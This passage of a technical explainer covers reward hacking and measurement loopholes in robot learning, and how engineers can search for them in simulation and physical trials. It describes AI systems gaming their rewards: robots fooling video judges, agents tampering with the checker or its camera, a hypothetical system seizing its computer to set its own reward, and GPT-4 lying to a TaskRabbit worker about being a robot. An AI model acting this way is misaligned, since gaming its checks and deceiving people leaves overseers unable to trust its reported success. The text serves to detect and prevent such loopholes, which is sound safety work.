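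*CriticHack* (2026) measured how changing the judge that supplies the reward affected a simulated robot learning a drawer task. The layout and learning algorithm stayed the same. At the start, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of episodes and handled the wrong object in 14.1%. In all five main training runs with rewards from Robometer, a model that judges robot videos, both successes and wrong-object failures increased. In five runs with rewards based on the simulator's exact record of task completion, successes increased at least as much, but wrong-object failures did not change. In one set of runs, Robometer's published test for success accepted 89% of the wrong-object failures but only 73% of the real successes.

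A second video judge, RoboReward, had the same effect. *Robometer* (2026) had already noted that RoboReward often gives top marks to a robot handling the wrong object on a cluttered table. *SOLE-R1* (2026) reports that when general-purpose models such as GPT-5 served as judges, learning mostly failed because the robot found behavior that looked like progress but did not complete the task. Newer models may judge better, but an engineer who plans to use one on the real robot should also include it in the simulated search.

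### The checker, its computer and the people nearby

Krakovna and colleagues point out that task specifications usually assume the agent can't affect the specification itself. That assumption holds in a sealed-off simulator, but in the real world the specification is a program on some computer or a preference in somebody's head, and an agent may be able to change either. Their extreme example is an advanced system that takes over the computer it runs on and sets its own reward. A milder one is a traffic system that nudges users toward destinations easier to reach.

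The can arm could interfere with its checker without any computer skills, by bumping the camera's stand. If the camera is 2 m from the shelf and at about the same height, tilting it down by 10 degrees raises every height it reports by about 35 cm (2 · tan 10°). A can on a lower shelf, at 0.60 m, could then seem to be on the right one. The simulator can't show this loophole because it has no camera.

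The software around a task can contain a loophole. Dharna and colleagues retell an experiment in which learning agents fought small battles in the game StarCraft II. The agents' rewards rose only because they had learned to run out of the area in which they controlled their units, after which the game's built-in AI took over and fought well. A simplified copy of the battle without the code that handed over control would not have contained this exploit.

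A route can also involve people, and a test environment without people cannot show such a route. In a safety test that the same collection describes, the language model GPT-4 needed a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. The researchers had suggested hiring somebody and passed the messages along, but the model generated the lie on its own.

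### Surroundings outside every scenario

A simulated room contains only the objects and people that its designers put there. If a colleague in the real room habitually puts stray cans back on the shelf, a robot can satisfy the formula without doing the job by leaving the can where the colleague will see it. Engineers are unlikely to simulate this habit, but a robot that learns in the real room could come to depend on it.

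A sensor's surroundings can also spoil its measurements. Li and colleagues list slush on the lens, sun glare and a truck blocking the view as problems for a car's red-light detector. Each is easy to simulate once somebody has listed it.

It is hard to find documented cases in which a team simulated a task, found no loophole, and later met one on the physical system. The weeding robot Oz comes fairly close. Its field tests revealed skidding and double detections of stakes that the simulation had missed, but these were controller faults, not loopholes. The evolved radio is a real loophole, but nobody had searched for it in simulation first. So there is good evidence that such loopholes exist, but very little about how common they are.

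### What each term assumes

The cheapest way to look for missed loopholes is to go through the formula and write down where each number will come from on the real system. The repaired can formula is

F≤28 G≤2 ( |h − 0.95| ≤ 0.01 and x ≥ 0.03 and d ≥ 0.05 )

where h is the can's height, x its distance behind the shelf's front edge, and d its distance from the gripper.

| Term | Source of the real value | What it assumes | How it could fail |
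|---|---|---|---|
| h | camera and marker | the marker is on the can and the camera hasn't moved | the marker comes off, or the arm bumps the camera |
| x | marker and a stored shelf position | the shelf hasn't moved | the arm pushes the shelf |
| d | marker and joint sensors | the marker shows where the can is | the marker is stuck to something else |
| G≤2 | stream of camera readings | each reading is new | the camera freezes on a good reading |

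The table shows a loophole that the repair did not close. All three distances depend on the same marker. If the marker sticks to the back of the shelf, at the height it would have on a standing can, and the gripper moves away, the formula can return as much as +0.01, the score for a properly placed can, even though the can is still on the floor.

A scale under the shelf board would close this gap, because it doesn't use the marker. It would also add the assumption that only the can presses on the board.

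Engineers can test many of these assumptions without a robot. For example, they can peel off the marker, hold it against the back of the shelf and see whether the checker reports success. This takes a minute and shows whether the checker can be fooled, but not whether the arm could create the same situation.

### Sensor models and faults in the simulator

Once the engineers have a list, they can add its entries to the simulator. The simulator then computes a reading as well as the true state, and the formula uses the reading. Ferguson and colleagues give a useful checklist of faults in the connection between a system and its monitor. The connection can lose a reading, repeat it, corrupt it or swap it with the next one.

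With both heights available, the search can look for measurement loopholes directly. Let ρ_read be the robustness value computed from the readings and ρ_true the value computed from the true state. The search maximizes

min( ρ_read, −ρ_true )

which is positive only when the readings satisfy the formula and the true state violates it. Under the original can formula, the run with the marker on the gripper scores min(0.20, 0.90) = +0.20. Holding the can in the air scores −0.20, because its true height satisfies the formula too. The impossible throw scores −18.9, so this search has no reason to return it.

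Each fault needs a physical cause, because a search that can corrupt readings freely will set the height to 5 m. For example, the marker might come off only when the gripper drags on it with more than a certain force, which engineers can measure by pulling on a few markers with a spring scale.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) added similar faults to simulated robots. In one task, a simulated arm could tamper with its reward by staying in a certain region. Random movements were unlikely to keep it there long enough, but a standard learning algorithm consistently found the trick when one episode's target lay inside the region, because the ordinary task then brought the arm there. A search with modelled faults should therefore include starting positions and targets close to the camera, the cables and anything else the checker depends on.

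### Real parts in the test

Engineers can replace parts of the simulator with real components, a practice called hardware-in-the-loop testing. A simple version sends simulated readings over the real network to the real checking program. This can reveal timeouts and frozen values that a direct call to the physics engine never produces. A fuller version points the real camera at a real can and marker, so that the search includes real glare and blocked views.

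Thompson ran the whole search on hardware, with about five seconds per candidate. The main run tested 50 candidates in each of 5,000 generations, 250,000 in all, and took two to three weeks. A robot arm that needs 30 seconds per run would take 87 days of continuous operation to test as many. Thompson's search could also run unattended because no setting of the cells could damage the chip. Few robot arms are that safe, so a physical search on one has to be much smaller or work within tight limits on speed and force.

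A search on one machine may also find tricks that work only on that machine. Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures. A robotics team could at least swap cameras, markers and lighting between trials. A trick that works with only one camera is still a problem if the robot will use that camera.

### What clean trials prove

Physical trials can reveal only failures that someone is able to notice. In the radio experiment, the score was high, and only the oscilloscope showed that something was wrong. For the can, the score should likewise be checked against something the formula doesn't use, such as a person who looks at the shelf after every run. Some trials should also run without the extra instruments, because those instruments, like the oscilloscope, may be part of what makes the behavior work.

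Suppose a loophole appears in a fraction p of runs. The chance that n independent runs all avoid it is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that n clean runs leave plausible, with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the rate | Time at two minutes per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 2 hours |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 hours |

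If the observer notices only half of the failures, the bound for 60 trials doubles to about 9.7%.

The trials also have to be independent. Sixty runs in one afternoon share the same light, marker and people in the room. If a loophole depends on something that changes from day to day, ten runs on each of six days count as only six trials, and the bound rises to 39%. The bound doesn't cover conditions that never occurred during the trials, such as a marker that has been handled for a year when every trial used a fresh one.

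The bound applies only to the policy that the engineers tested, not to what it becomes after more training. Suppose an arm normally places the can properly but knocks the marker onto the gripper once in 1,000 runs. There is a 94% chance that this accident won't occur in 60 trials. If the engineers then continue training with the original formula as the reward, the accident earns +0.20 and a proper placement only +0.05, so training will tend to make the accident more common.

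A stronger optimizer also produces a different policy. Krakovna and colleagues note that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate way around a slightly wrong specification, while a poorer one would end up closer to the intended behavior. Clean trials from before a change of optimizer therefore don't count toward the new policy's total, even if the formula, the robot and the room are the same.
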